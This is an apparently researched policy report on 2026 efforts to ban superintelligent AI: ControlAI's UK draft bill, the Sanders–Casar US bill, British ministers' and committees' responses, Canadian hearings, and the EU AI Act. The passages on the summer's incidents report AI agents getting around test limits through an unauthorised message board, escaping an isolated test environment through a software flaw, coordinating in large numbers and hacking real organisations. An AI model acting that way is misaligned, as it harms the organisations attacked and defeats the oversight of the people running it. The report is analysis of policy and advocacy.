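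Good intentions are no defence, so a security firm that trained an automated hacker to find weaknesses in its clients' networks could be breaking the law. The ban also binds the Crown and has no exemption for the intelligence services, which might want such a model for the same purpose. "Acquiring money" includes running a profitable business, so a company that improved an AI agent's ability to run one unsupervised could also be breaking the law. None of these rules on precursors would apply until ministers made regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for most of those regulations.

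The ban on automated research would affect current practice most, since companies already use AI to build their next models. The draft bans such research only when AI systems influence the aims or methods and no person has approved these before each important stage. A researcher could still use an AI assistant if she approved its plans in advance.

Inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's models. They could also stop the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity that risked contributing to superintelligence. If a precursor skill in an existing model became dangerous, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction lasting up to six months, even if the company had broken no law. Neither power comes with a specific right of appeal, so a company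 would have to rely on the general right to ask a court to review a minister's decision.

A company that developed superintelligence would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order its models destroyed. Recklessness would be enough for a conviction. If someone's work had materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence.

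The draft balances these provisions with some protections. Ministers would have to publish the evidence for each precaution they imposed on developers, explain why it was no stricter than necessary, and review that assessment at least every six months. They would also have to set up schemes to protect whistleblowers and people who reported their own accidents.

The draft also has mistakes in its cross-references. The section on fines for developers who ignore the precautions refers to a subsection about the minister's duty to review evidence instead of the one that creates the offence. Read literally, it provides no penalty for those developers. A committee of MPs could correct this quickly if the bill reached that stage.

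### The duty to seek a treaty

The draft bill would require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement that bans superintelligence, includes inspections and puts pressure on countries that stay out. It also calls for at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year, emergency plans that officials would rehearse every six months, and an annual report to Parliament. The law could oblige a minister to seek an agreement but could not guarantee one, and Sobel acknowledged in The House that his bill might not, "on its own", deliver it.

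The domestic ban would begin three months after the bill became law, whatever other countries did. This leaves it open to Lord Markham's objection in January to a "one-sided moratorium". The draft does not cover work done wholly abroad, so it would restrict Google DeepMind's London researchers but not most of their American competitors. Supporters can reply that Britain would be more persuasive if it had already accepted the rule it wanted others to adopt. The government would prefer the international agreement to come before a domestic ban.

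### The September letter and the second reading

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. It told reporters that a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower action against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a treaty and build "a coalition of the willing". The signatories of the letter, which ControlAI published, included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, as well as Foster and Lord Goldsmith, who had both called for a ban in January's debates. Stan reported no change in the government's position.

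The signatories wanted a ban, but they may not have supported everything in the draft. A former minister could agree that Britain should prohibit superintelligence without having considered whether a company should be allowed to train an AI agent to make money.

The Commons was due to give the bill its second reading, the first debate on its general principles, on Friday 13 November, but probably did not. MPs often run out of time on Fridays before they reach bills of this kind, and five days later Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, wrote as though no such debate had taken place. The headline is weak evidence, because MPs had already discussed regulating advanced AI in Westminster Hall in December 2025. If MPs did not reach the bill, Sobel could name another day for it, but its chances would be no better without government support.

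### The American bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing a similar bill. Sanders's office announced it on 3 September, and the two legislators unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

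*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Today's leading models arguably meet the first definition of superintelligence already, and many existing chatbots can deceive humans.

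The hacking model shows how much depends on the choice of definition.

| Definition of superintelligence | Does it include a narrow hacking model that a person directs? |
|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at practically every cognitive task | No |
| NC12's phrase about autonomy, oversight and stability | Probably not, because the model does not act autonomously |
| ControlAI's draft bill | Probably yes, if it can defeat the police or intelligence services |
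| Sanders and Casar's bill | Probably not, unless it could plan and carry out a takeover |

ControlAI had a hand in both British texts, and they give different answers.

In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quoted endorsements of the American bill from two unexpected supporters, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the bill. President Trump had told the United Nations that week that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win outright.

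Pinsent Masons reported that ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Both bills use the word "precursor", but that is weak evidence that the group helped write Sanders's bill. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a recent Senate speech and was still pressing for the bill (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

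### Should a campaign group write the law?

Backbenchers have a practical reason to accept an outside draft, because few could produce one themselves. ControlAI's bill has 42 sections and covers criminal law, inspections, computer chips and treaty negotiations. An office of five could not write it alongside casework, and government lawyers do not normally draft bills that the government opposes. Without groups such as ControlAI, a backbencher with an ambitious proposal might only be able to argue for it in a speech.

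A draft is also easier to criticise than a slogan such as "Ban superintelligence", which leaves unclear whether a hacking model counts. ControlAI published its text under its own name, so lawyers, companies and other campaigners could find its weaknesses and take the group's aims into account. Listeners can't do the same when a legislator repeats a briefing in a speech without naming its source.

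The argument against letting a campaign group draft legislation is that definitions determine much of what a law does, and the group has an interest in writing them broadly. A loophole could defeat ControlAI's whole purpose, while an overbroad ban would do the group little harm but would harm security firms, researchers and anyone who would have used their products. An AI company would have the opposite incentive and would probably draft too narrowly. Legislators who support the general aim may not notice either problem, because few of them will read the subsections that contain the important choices.

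ControlAI's draft lends some support to this objection. Its title and the publicity around it concern superintelligence, but its rules on skills and automated research would restrict work that companies do now. ControlAI may well believe that these restrictions are necessary because a ban that waited for a superintelligent system to appear would come too late. That is a serious argument, but it should be made openly to Parliament rather than left implicit in the draft's definition of a precursor.

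So far the harm has been small, because a private member's bill that the government opposes is mainly a way to start an argument. If ministers took up the idea, their lawyers would almost certainly rewrite the text. Amendments to government bills need closer attention, since most government bills become law and MPs may have only minutes to consider each change. NC12 was the more cautious of the two texts, but it had the better chance of becoming law. A sponsor using an outside draft could reduce the risk by showing it to someone with different interests, such as a cyber-security firm, and asking which of the firm's current products the bill would make illegal.

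## The House of Commons and the government in autumn 2026

On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). Ten months earlier, ministers had answered similar warnings in the House of Lords with general assurances. ControlAI had spent two years trying to bring about this kind of change and could reasonably claim some of the credit.

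But any of several other events in 2026 could have changed what MPs and ministers said about AI, even if no campaigner had briefed them. Over the summer, AI agents broke out of tests and hacked real organisations. Researchers left AI companies and warned the public about what those companies were building, and Burnham became Prime Minister.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Known link to an advocacy group |
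|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face; Burnham's new administration reorganises science and technology policy | None |
| 7 September | The AI minister's statement on incidents with AI agents | None |
| 8–11 September | Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, and a letter supporting it from more than 70 MPs and peers | ControlAI drafted the bill and published the letter |
| October | The government proposes a power to inspect AI companies | Two groups had worked on earlier amendments to the same bill |
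| 12 October | House of Commons Library briefing on AI safety | None |
| 18 November | Select committee report on AI safety | None |
| 19 November | Ben Lake's debate on advanced AI | Lake supports ControlAI's campaign |
| 29 November | The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham | None |
| 30 November | Burnham's answers to MPs | None |

### The summer's incidents

MPs were asking about the most extreme risks before the incidents. On 20 May, an MP cited warnings from "leading scientists, industry figures and Nobel laureates" about existential risks from AI and asked how ministers would move beyond voluntary commitments, according to Westminster Brief, a website that reproduces parliamentary proceedings. ControlAI's campaign statement mentions the same three groups, which may be a sign that ControlAI had briefed the MP, though anyone listing the best-known people who have warned about AI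 would probably mention them too.

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had used an unauthorised message board to get around the limits of their test. In a letter dated Friday 4 September, the science committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She gave him two weeks to reply. He issued a written statement the following Monday, probably too soon for her letter to have prompted it.

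Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported agents doing things their operators had not intended. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days.

Narayan also gave reasons for calm, saying that every incident happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. He thought existing security practices and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them, but added that the affected organisations had met their own countries' cyber-security standards. These points suggest that the remedy lies mainly with developers, yet he announced no new legal duty for them. The measures he listed included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological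 threats and one to prepare the government to respond to incidents with AI agents.

The AI minister did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and he named no advocacy group. Most of what he wrote is about these incidents, which he could hardly have ignored. ControlAI published its draft bill on the same day, so ministers may have wanted to show that they were already acting, but the incidents are enough to explain the statement.

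The groups have a better claim to some credit for the power to inspect AI companies, which the government proposed in October and put in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. PauseAI UK and ControlAI had worked on amendments to that bill earlier in the year, and may have helped to make it an obvious place for rules on AI. However, their amendments dealt mainly with shutting systems down and reporting failures. The incidents also explain the timing better than the groups' work does, since the groups had made their proposals months before the summer.

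Ministers still did not promise the law on powerful AI models that Labour's manifesto had offered. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

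Narayan argued there that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but that risk is not a ban on training. Narayan had written in December 2025, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". The campaigning and incidents since then had not persuaded him that superintelligence needed its own law.

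### Whose evidence MPs heard

The House of Commons Library published its briefing on AI safety on 12 October. In her online summary, Rough describes the incidents in Narayan's words and links to his statement. She supports other points with links to academic journals, company documents and a paper from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. For the argument that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, she links to a Guardian article about Anthropic researchers. None of her links leads to a campaign group.

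In January, by contrast, the House of Lords Library had summarised ControlAI's proposals. The difference may be due to the briefings' scope and the sources available, rather than to librarians becoming warier of campaigners. The Lords briefing was for a debate on whether advanced AI could be controlled, while Rough was introducing AI safety as a whole, including biased medical tools and cybercrime. By October she could also cite real incidents and company employees for points that had previously come mostly from campaigners and researchers.

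Byrne's committee had been examining AI and the workforce before it turned to AI safety. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him opening the final panel of the workforce inquiry on 8 July. By October, he was starting a new inquiry into AI safety. The announcement, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), cited fresh testimony from whistleblowers, resignations by safety experts and warnings from senior security figures.

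The first hearing, on 13 October, had three panels. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The committee did not hold a panel for campaigners. Byrne said afterwards that officials had admitted the government still did not know how or when it would act.

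A reorganisation of Whitehall departments may also have contributed. Saran reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026) that by late July Burnham's administration was breaking up the science and technology department. Byrne's committee had scrutinised only the business department, and now covers its successor, which has innovation and science in its title. AI safety had therefore become a more natural subject for the committee, whatever its members thought of the incidents.

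The committee agreed its report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, and published it eight days later. The footnotes to the opening pages cite oral evidence, government documents, the OECD and MI5, but no advocacy group. The oral evidence includes an April hearing whose witnesses, according to the Business and Trade Committee, were two academics, Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall. These footnotes support the committee's general case for acting. Advocacy groups could still have influenced the detailed recommendations through written evidence.

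The report's argument also differs from ControlAI's. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee begins with the economic benefits of AI, which it estimates at up to £38 billion in extra output each year, and argues that Britain will miss out on them if people do not trust the technology. It recommends legislation as one of five approaches, alongside a duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. An MP could accept the committee's argument and recommendations without being concerned about human extinction.

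The committee stressed that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Others disagreed about who should hold stronger powers. ControlAI's draft bill gives the Home Secretary the power to suspend dangerous work, while the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published on 14 September.

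The chair was Alex Sobel, who had introduced ControlAI's bill six days earlier. His committee wanted protections across the whole supply chain, and he said that people should know when AI is used in decisions that affect them. Sobel's statements about AI legislation therefore cannot all be attributed to ControlAI's briefings, because some come from a separate parliamentary inquiry into human rights.

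### Ben Lake's debate

Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, had spoken about superintelligence in a Westminster Hall debate in December 2025. In October 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported that he would speak on the subject again on the evening of 26 October. That debate probably did not take place then, because Lake later described his debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. The December debate does not count as an earlier one because it was held in Westminster Hall, not in the chamber.

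Davies previewed the speech on the day. Lake planned to ask for limits on "runaway machine intelligence", binding rules for the most powerful systems, and British leadership of an international effort through the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He had made similar requests a year earlier, including one for a global prohibition on superintelligence, so neither the summer's incidents nor Burnham's arrival can explain his position.

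The incidents did give him better evidence, because a breach of a real government system is harder to dismiss as artificial than a test. In December, he had relied partly on Apollo Research's tests of AI models. By November, he could cite AI agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States, and an engineer who had left Anthropic and warned of an existential threat within the decade.

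ControlAI may have helped Lake with both speeches, but naming it in his acknowledgements would add little to what its public list already shows. The wording of his requests does not show whether it helped, either. ControlAI's statement mentions "binding" rules for the most powerful AI, but it was quoting Labour's manifesto. "Runaway machine intelligence" is a more promising clue because the phrase is unusual, and Mansfield's October report had used the ordinary term "superintelligent AI". If a briefing from before 19 November contains "runaway machine intelligence", it is a likely source.

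### What Burnham said had influenced him

Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees, and read out part of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors. The directors stressed their uncertainty but believed that on the current course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

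The letter was the most authoritative warning of the autumn, but it is unlikely to have changed Burnham's mind. He had received it only the day before he spoke to MPs, and he told them he had already taken considerable advice. In September he had promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. The Institute is part of the government, and Downing Street published the letter on the afternoon he quoted it, so the letter was probably part of a planned announcement.

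Narayan's September statement had also contained the directors' main warning, that there would be a significant risk to the public if AI's abilities outpaced the methods for controlling it. Officials probably contributed to both texts. But Byrne's committee also wrote that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and Lake said something similar about regulation. By November the comparison was too common to help trace anyone's source.

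In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham attributed his intervention to the Institute, to conversations with other leaders and to the AI companies, including Anthropic. "Even they are becoming worried", he said of people at the companies. He credited Rishi Sunak, a former Prime Minister, with founding the Institute, and said the King had been bringing people together to discuss AI. He did not name any campaign group as a source.

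This is only weak evidence against the briefings. Burnham's government had rejected the ban that ControlAI wanted, and a Prime Minister who wants other countries to listen has good reason to cite scientists and company leaders rather than campaigners. Burnham also had recent cyber-attacks on his mind. There was evidence that AI had assisted one on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, although some of that increase could be due to organisations getting better at recognising them.

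Burnham offered four principles. The first three were human control at every level, openness about risks, and independent checks on developers. The fourth was that AI should be a force for good, with developers keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them. Byrne told him that these principles echoed the committee's report, but Burnham said he had drawn them from recent conversations. The table compares both sets of proposals with earlier ones from outside groups.

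| Subject | Earlier proposal from an outside group | Committee, 18 November | Burnham, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Ada Lovelace Institute: compulsory tests before release | Legal powers to access models, safety evidence before release | Independent experts check developers, possibly from inside their labs |
| Incidents | PauseAI UK: reports of new kinds of AI failure | Compulsory reports | Rapid reports from developers |
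| Stopping a system | ControlAI and Sobel: emergency shutdown of data centres | Power to restrict or halt deployment | Ability to intervene when AI goes wrong |
| Whistleblowers | ControlAI: schemes to protect them | Stronger protection | Not one of the principles |
| Superintelligence | ControlAI: a ban | Not among the ten gaps | Not one of the principles |

The overlap is largest on measures that many people had proposed. Lord Tarassenko, for example, opposed a moratorium on superintelligence but had suggested giving the AI Security Institute legal powers to test models. A proposal to ban superintelligence would have been a much clearer sign of ControlAI's influence, but neither the committee nor Burnham made one.

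Burnham's choice of the G20 is the best evidence that the campaign reached him, but it is not conclusive. On 11 September, the MPs and peers who supported Sobel's bill wrote to ask him to use Britain's presidency to pursue a treaty. Later that month, he told his party conference that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and follow this with a "new global code". This timing is consistent with the campaign having influenced him, and ControlAI had also presented a draft bill to Downing Street. But he might have chosen AI anyway, since any Prime Minister about to chair the G20 needs an issue to lead on and Britain had already hosted the first AI safety summit. A code that aims to "capture" AI's benefits also falls short of the treaty that the letter requested.

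### Weighing the explanations

The incidents best explain Narayan's statement, and probably much of the attention that followed. They gave MPs something specific to ask about, and Onwurah, the Library and Byrne's committee all referred to them. But they could not have prompted the questions about existential risk that MPs were asking in May, or Lake's support for a global prohibition. Briefings and scientists' earlier public warnings more likely explain both.

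Warnings from company staff probably did most to bring extinction back into the discussion. Breese credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention. Former employees also opened the committee's inquiry, and Lake planned to cite one. The effect of these warnings is hard to separate from that of the briefings, because ControlAI has always relied on what company insiders say. An MP who quoted Coxon could have read about him in a newspaper or in a campaigner's note.

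Official testing gave the government its own reasons to worry, independent of campaigners. In May, the AI Security Institute reported that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Its staff could also brief ministers on their findings from models that outsiders could not test.

The effect of a new Prime Minister is harder to judge because Burnham's administration and the Hugging Face attack both date from July, so comparing the months before and after can't separate their effects. Narayan is a partial check because he dealt with AI in both governments. His reluctance to legislate changed little, while the Prime Minister's office became much more vocal, so Burnham's own priorities probably mattered. But Narayan had also been promoted to attend Cabinet and was speaking for a different Prime Minister.

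These causes may also have depended on one another. Suppose that Lake would not have sought a debate without ControlAI's help, and that MPs would not have given him time in the chamber without the incidents. ControlAI could then truthfully say that the debate would not have happened without the group, but the same would be true of the incidents, so dividing the credit into percentages would make no sense.

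### Evidence that could separate them

Dated drafts would be the most direct evidence. If a Downing Street draft from before 10 November already contained Burnham's four principles, he probably did not take them from Byrne's report. If the principles appeared only after the Institute's letter arrived, the letter mattered more than its timing suggests. A draft of Lake's speech, with a record of who changed what, would show which requests came from him and which from a group.

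For members of Parliament in general, it is useful to compare those who had met ControlAI before July with those who had not. Suppose each group had 100 members, and that 10 of the briefed members and 2 of the others spoke about loss of control in the six months before the incidents. Suppose that 30 and 12 did so in the next six months. The increase would be 20 among the briefed members and 10 among the others. If events alone would have added the same number to each group, the briefings would account for the remaining 10 in the briefed group.

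However, comparing proportional increases gives the opposite result. In this invented example, the number of speakers tripled among briefed members and rose sixfold among the rest. A researcher would have to choose the measure before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever one supported their preferred answer.

The two groups would also differ in how interested they already were in AI risk. A fairer comparison would use members who had accepted an invitation but were not due to meet until after July. Earlier speeches in Hansard would show whether the two groups had started from a similar position.

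Fortune (2026) put the number of ControlAI's supporters at more than 125 on 30 July, roughly the same as in early May. If signatures rose sharply in August and September while the number of meetings stayed the same, the incidents were probably making ControlAI's case more persuasive. To check this, outsiders would need the names and dates for each meeting and signature, which ControlAI could compile from its records.

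## Canada and the European Union

In Canada, ControlAI gave private briefings and testified publicly to parliamentary committees. In the European Union, the Future of Life Institute, a US-based non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, tried to change a law while governments and politicians were still negotiating it. The EU then adopted binding rules, while Canada has so far had hearings and a campaign statement.

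### Who called the Canadian hearings

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group's work "led to" a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. lgonza wrote in May 2026 that one staff member had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, "resulting in" multiple hearings. That staff member is Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who formerly worked with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, an institute in Quebec. ControlAI now puts the total at more than 120 MPs and senators.

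The number of meetings is plausible. Lobbied's *Samuel Buteau*, a web page that tracks Buteau's contacts with public officials, counts 114 communications in a year. ControlAI says he briefed 34 legislators in February 2026. Lobbied names 27 people he contacted that month and lists contacts on three more days without naming the people.

The claim about the hearings is much harder to support. The hearings began with a motion from Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, at the House of Commons ethics committee on 17 September 2025. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #3 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he quoted the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and argued that a warning from the people building the technology deserved study. He did not mention ControlAI. In November he told the committee that the statement "blew me away", and openparliament.ca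 also records him praising a June article on AI in the newspaper La Presse.

Neither ControlAI nor lgonza describes a meeting between Buteau and Thériault before the motion, and the contacts that Lobbied lists from February 2026 onwards came too late to explain the motion. The two could still have met beforehand, because a start nine months before lgonza's article would have been in about August 2025, a few weeks before the motion.

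Other legislators were turning to AI that autumn. The Commons industry committee adopted a motion for a study on 22 September, and the Senate authorised another on 2 October. One new campaigner is unlikely to have prompted all three studies. Canada had a new minister for AI, and an earlier AI bill had died before becoming law, so committees had other reasons to study the subject. AI Governance and Safety Canada, another advocacy group, had also been sending the federal government recommendations since 2022.

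ControlAI may still have influenced what happened after the motion passed. The House of Commons' *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2025), the minutes of the September sitting, shows that the committee agreed to hold at least four meetings, invite the minister and report to the House. The committee had not yet chosen its witnesses, so a group could still have influence by suggesting good ones.

### The witnesses

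The table lists the witnesses at five of the ethics committee's meetings.

| Date | Witnesses | Known link to ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer; Malo Bourgon, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | None |
| 1 December 2025 | Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture; a representative of the law firm INQ Law | Leahy advised the group and Alfour helped found it |
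| 26 January 2026 | Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, AI Governance and Safety Canada; Etienne Brisson, Human Line Project; Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI; Andrea Miotti, ControlAI | Miotti founded and runs it |
| 2 February 2026 | Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute; David Krueger, Université de Montréal; the Privacy Commissioner | Krueger has endorsed its Canadian campaign |
| 5 February 2026 | Evan Solomon, the AI minister | None |

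The agenda for 1 December listed Leahy and Alfour only as executives of Conjecture, the AI safety company from which ControlAI grew. Both men told the committee about their roles at ControlAI, but anyone who counted witnesses by the organisation on the agenda would find one from ControlAI instead of three.

In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Leahy asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as a "national and global security threat", negotiate an international prohibition and prevent its development on Canadian soil. Miotti made the same three requests eight weeks later, according to the House of Commons' *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2026). The Senate of Canada also heard from Leahy in April 2026, this time as ControlAI's US director.

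Other witnesses shared ControlAI's fears but had different priorities. Bourgon, whose organisation was warning about superintelligence long before ControlAI existed, wanted Canada to start a global conversation and suggested that MPs question the heads of AI companies under oath. Tessari L'Allié wanted Canada to draft a treaty that the United States and China might sign in a crisis, and also asked for support for displaced workers and a national consultation. Adler stressed independent auditors and verifiable international agreements. Brisson talked mainly about people who had become psychotic after long conversations with chatbots, and said his group had collected 300 such cases in eight months.

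The committee also heard opposing evidence from Guilmain, who said that "newer doesn't mean better", since privacy, copyright and liability law already apply to AI. He thought Parliament should look for gaps in existing laws before writing new ones. He said that the failed Canadian bill contained at least 70 references to future regulations in 20 pages, and that its repeated assessments would have been impractical for many businesses. According to the House of Commons transcript, he also said that superintelligence would not arrive overnight.

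His argument is stronger against a broad law on ordinary uses of AI than against a ban on superintelligence. A privacy commissioner can investigate how a company uses personal data, but could do little about a system that nobody can shut down. But if superintelligence is decades away, Parliament has time to follow his advice and wait. None of the witnesses in the table worked for a leading AI developer at the time, so MPs could not put the warnings to the companies at these meetings.

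### What the members asked

Most members were more interested in AI's present harms. On 26 January, the Conservative Michael Barrett asked about sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage suicide, and suggested that these problems might have to be dealt with first. His colleague Michael Cooper asked about children's use of chatbots, and the Liberal Leslie Church asked how companies could label AI-generated text. Gabriel Hardy, another Conservative, asked about jobs and data centres' use of water. British MPs had covered an equally wide range of subjects in their debate on AI safety the month before.

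Some members questioned the case for a ban. On 1 December, Hardy asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and other countries did not. Barrett asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty. Alfour replied that any country that built superintelligence would lose control of it, so nobody could win that race. He accepted that countries do benefit from racing to build weaker systems, and said this is why an agreement matters. His answer gives any government that believes superintelligence is uncontrollable a reason to want a treaty, but it does not explain how governments would detect cheating.

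The Liberal Abdelhaq Sari, who has taught AI, pressed them on enforcement, pointing out that software crosses borders much more easily than nuclear material. Leahy agreed that this was a difficulty. Uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to hide, he said, but a superintelligent system could be a computer file that nobody can ever delete. He therefore wanted governments to control its development, which still needs large data centres. When Sari raised the same objection in January, Miotti compared AI to human cloning, which many countries banned after Britain and Japan did. However, hundreds of billions of dollars are going into advanced AI, whereas few companies stood to make a fortune from human cloning.

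Thériault used the witnesses' arguments more than any other member. In September he said he did not want "to unnecessarily slow down technological development". On 26 January, after hearing Bourgon, Leahy and Alfour, he asked Tessari L'Allié why Canada should not focus on a global ban. Later that day he read out a passage from ControlAI's written brief that distinguished specialised AI from powerful general-purpose systems, and asked Miotti to expand on it.

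This looks more like persuasion than anything in the British debates, because Thériault's earlier and later positions are both on record. The evidence is not conclusive, since he may have favoured a ban all along and kept his motion broad to win the other parties' support, or he may have been testing the witness. If the hearings did change his mind, Bourgon deserves some of the credit.

On 26 January Thériault also repeated Dario Amodei's 2024 guess that researchers understood about 3% of how AI models work. Lord Goldsmith and Lord Clement-Jones both used the figure in the House of Lords that month. Leahy had given it to the committee on 1 December, and both he and Thériault presented it as recent. Leahy's testimony shows that people at ControlAI were using the figure before the peers did, which makes it more likely that the group was the peers' source too.

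### Reports, supporters and the government's response

The committees were slow to finish their work. In late April 2026, the ethics committee's chair blamed competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship for the committee's lack of attention to AI, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). The industry committee, which also heard from ControlAI, held its last meeting on AI on 16 June, and Giuliani (2026), writing for Mines Action Canada, expected its report in the autumn. The committees had therefore not yet reached conclusions when ControlAI and lgonza first claimed credit for the hearings.

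ControlAI can more plausibly take credit for the support it won from individual legislators. Its campaign statement for Canada is more demanding than the British one because it calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 MPs and senators backed the statement at its launch in 2026, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

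ControlAI's web page names 12 individual supporters, and Lobbied shows that Buteau contacted at least nine of them between February and May 2026. They include former cabinet ministers Judy Sgro, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson. The briefings are the most likely explanation for most of these signatures, although some supporters may have agreed before he contacted them.

The other entry on the page is Martin Champoux, who signed for all the Bloc Québécois MPs. The party has a little over 20, so one decision supplied about two thirds of the campaign's support. Thériault, a member of the party, had spent months questioning witnesses about superintelligence, so the hearings may have helped ControlAI's campaign at least as much as the campaign helped bring them about.

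The government has acted mainly on other risks. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would require the companies behind chatbots to act responsibly. *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) reported that Tessari L'Allié called it a good first step whose effect would depend on the details. The bill addresses the harms that most committee members had asked about, although news coverage of those harms is enough to explain that focus.

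Prime Minister Mark Carney called for an international "technology stability board" in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had worked, of gambling with people's lives. Carney compared the board to the Financial Stability Board, through which countries coordinate financial regulation. His proposal is close to ControlAI's request that Canada build a coalition, but it does not include a prohibition. Asked that week whether AI poses an existential risk, Solomon said only that the government takes "all the risks seriously". He announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to develop a safer kind of AI.

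The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) also quoted Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere. He objected that a 10% chance of extinction is a "gut vibe check" that people present as a measurement. He is right that nobody can calculate such a number, but an uncertain risk can still justify precautions. Gomez also warned that a few large American companies could write rules that keep out competitors. Cohere would be one of those competitors, so he has an interest in the argument too.

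### The gap in Europe's AI Act

The Future of Life Institute began working on European legislation several years before Aguirre and Tegmark testified to the Canadian committee. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act that regulated systems according to their intended purpose. A program for sorting job applications would count as high-risk and face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none.

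General-purpose AI did not fit this scheme. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 can sort job applications, write poems or answer medical questions, even if its developer did not specifically intend any of these uses. A small company that built a recruitment tool on such a model would have had to show that the tool met the high-risk rules, even though the company could not inspect the model's training data or correct its faults. The model's developer could do both, but might have had no duties.

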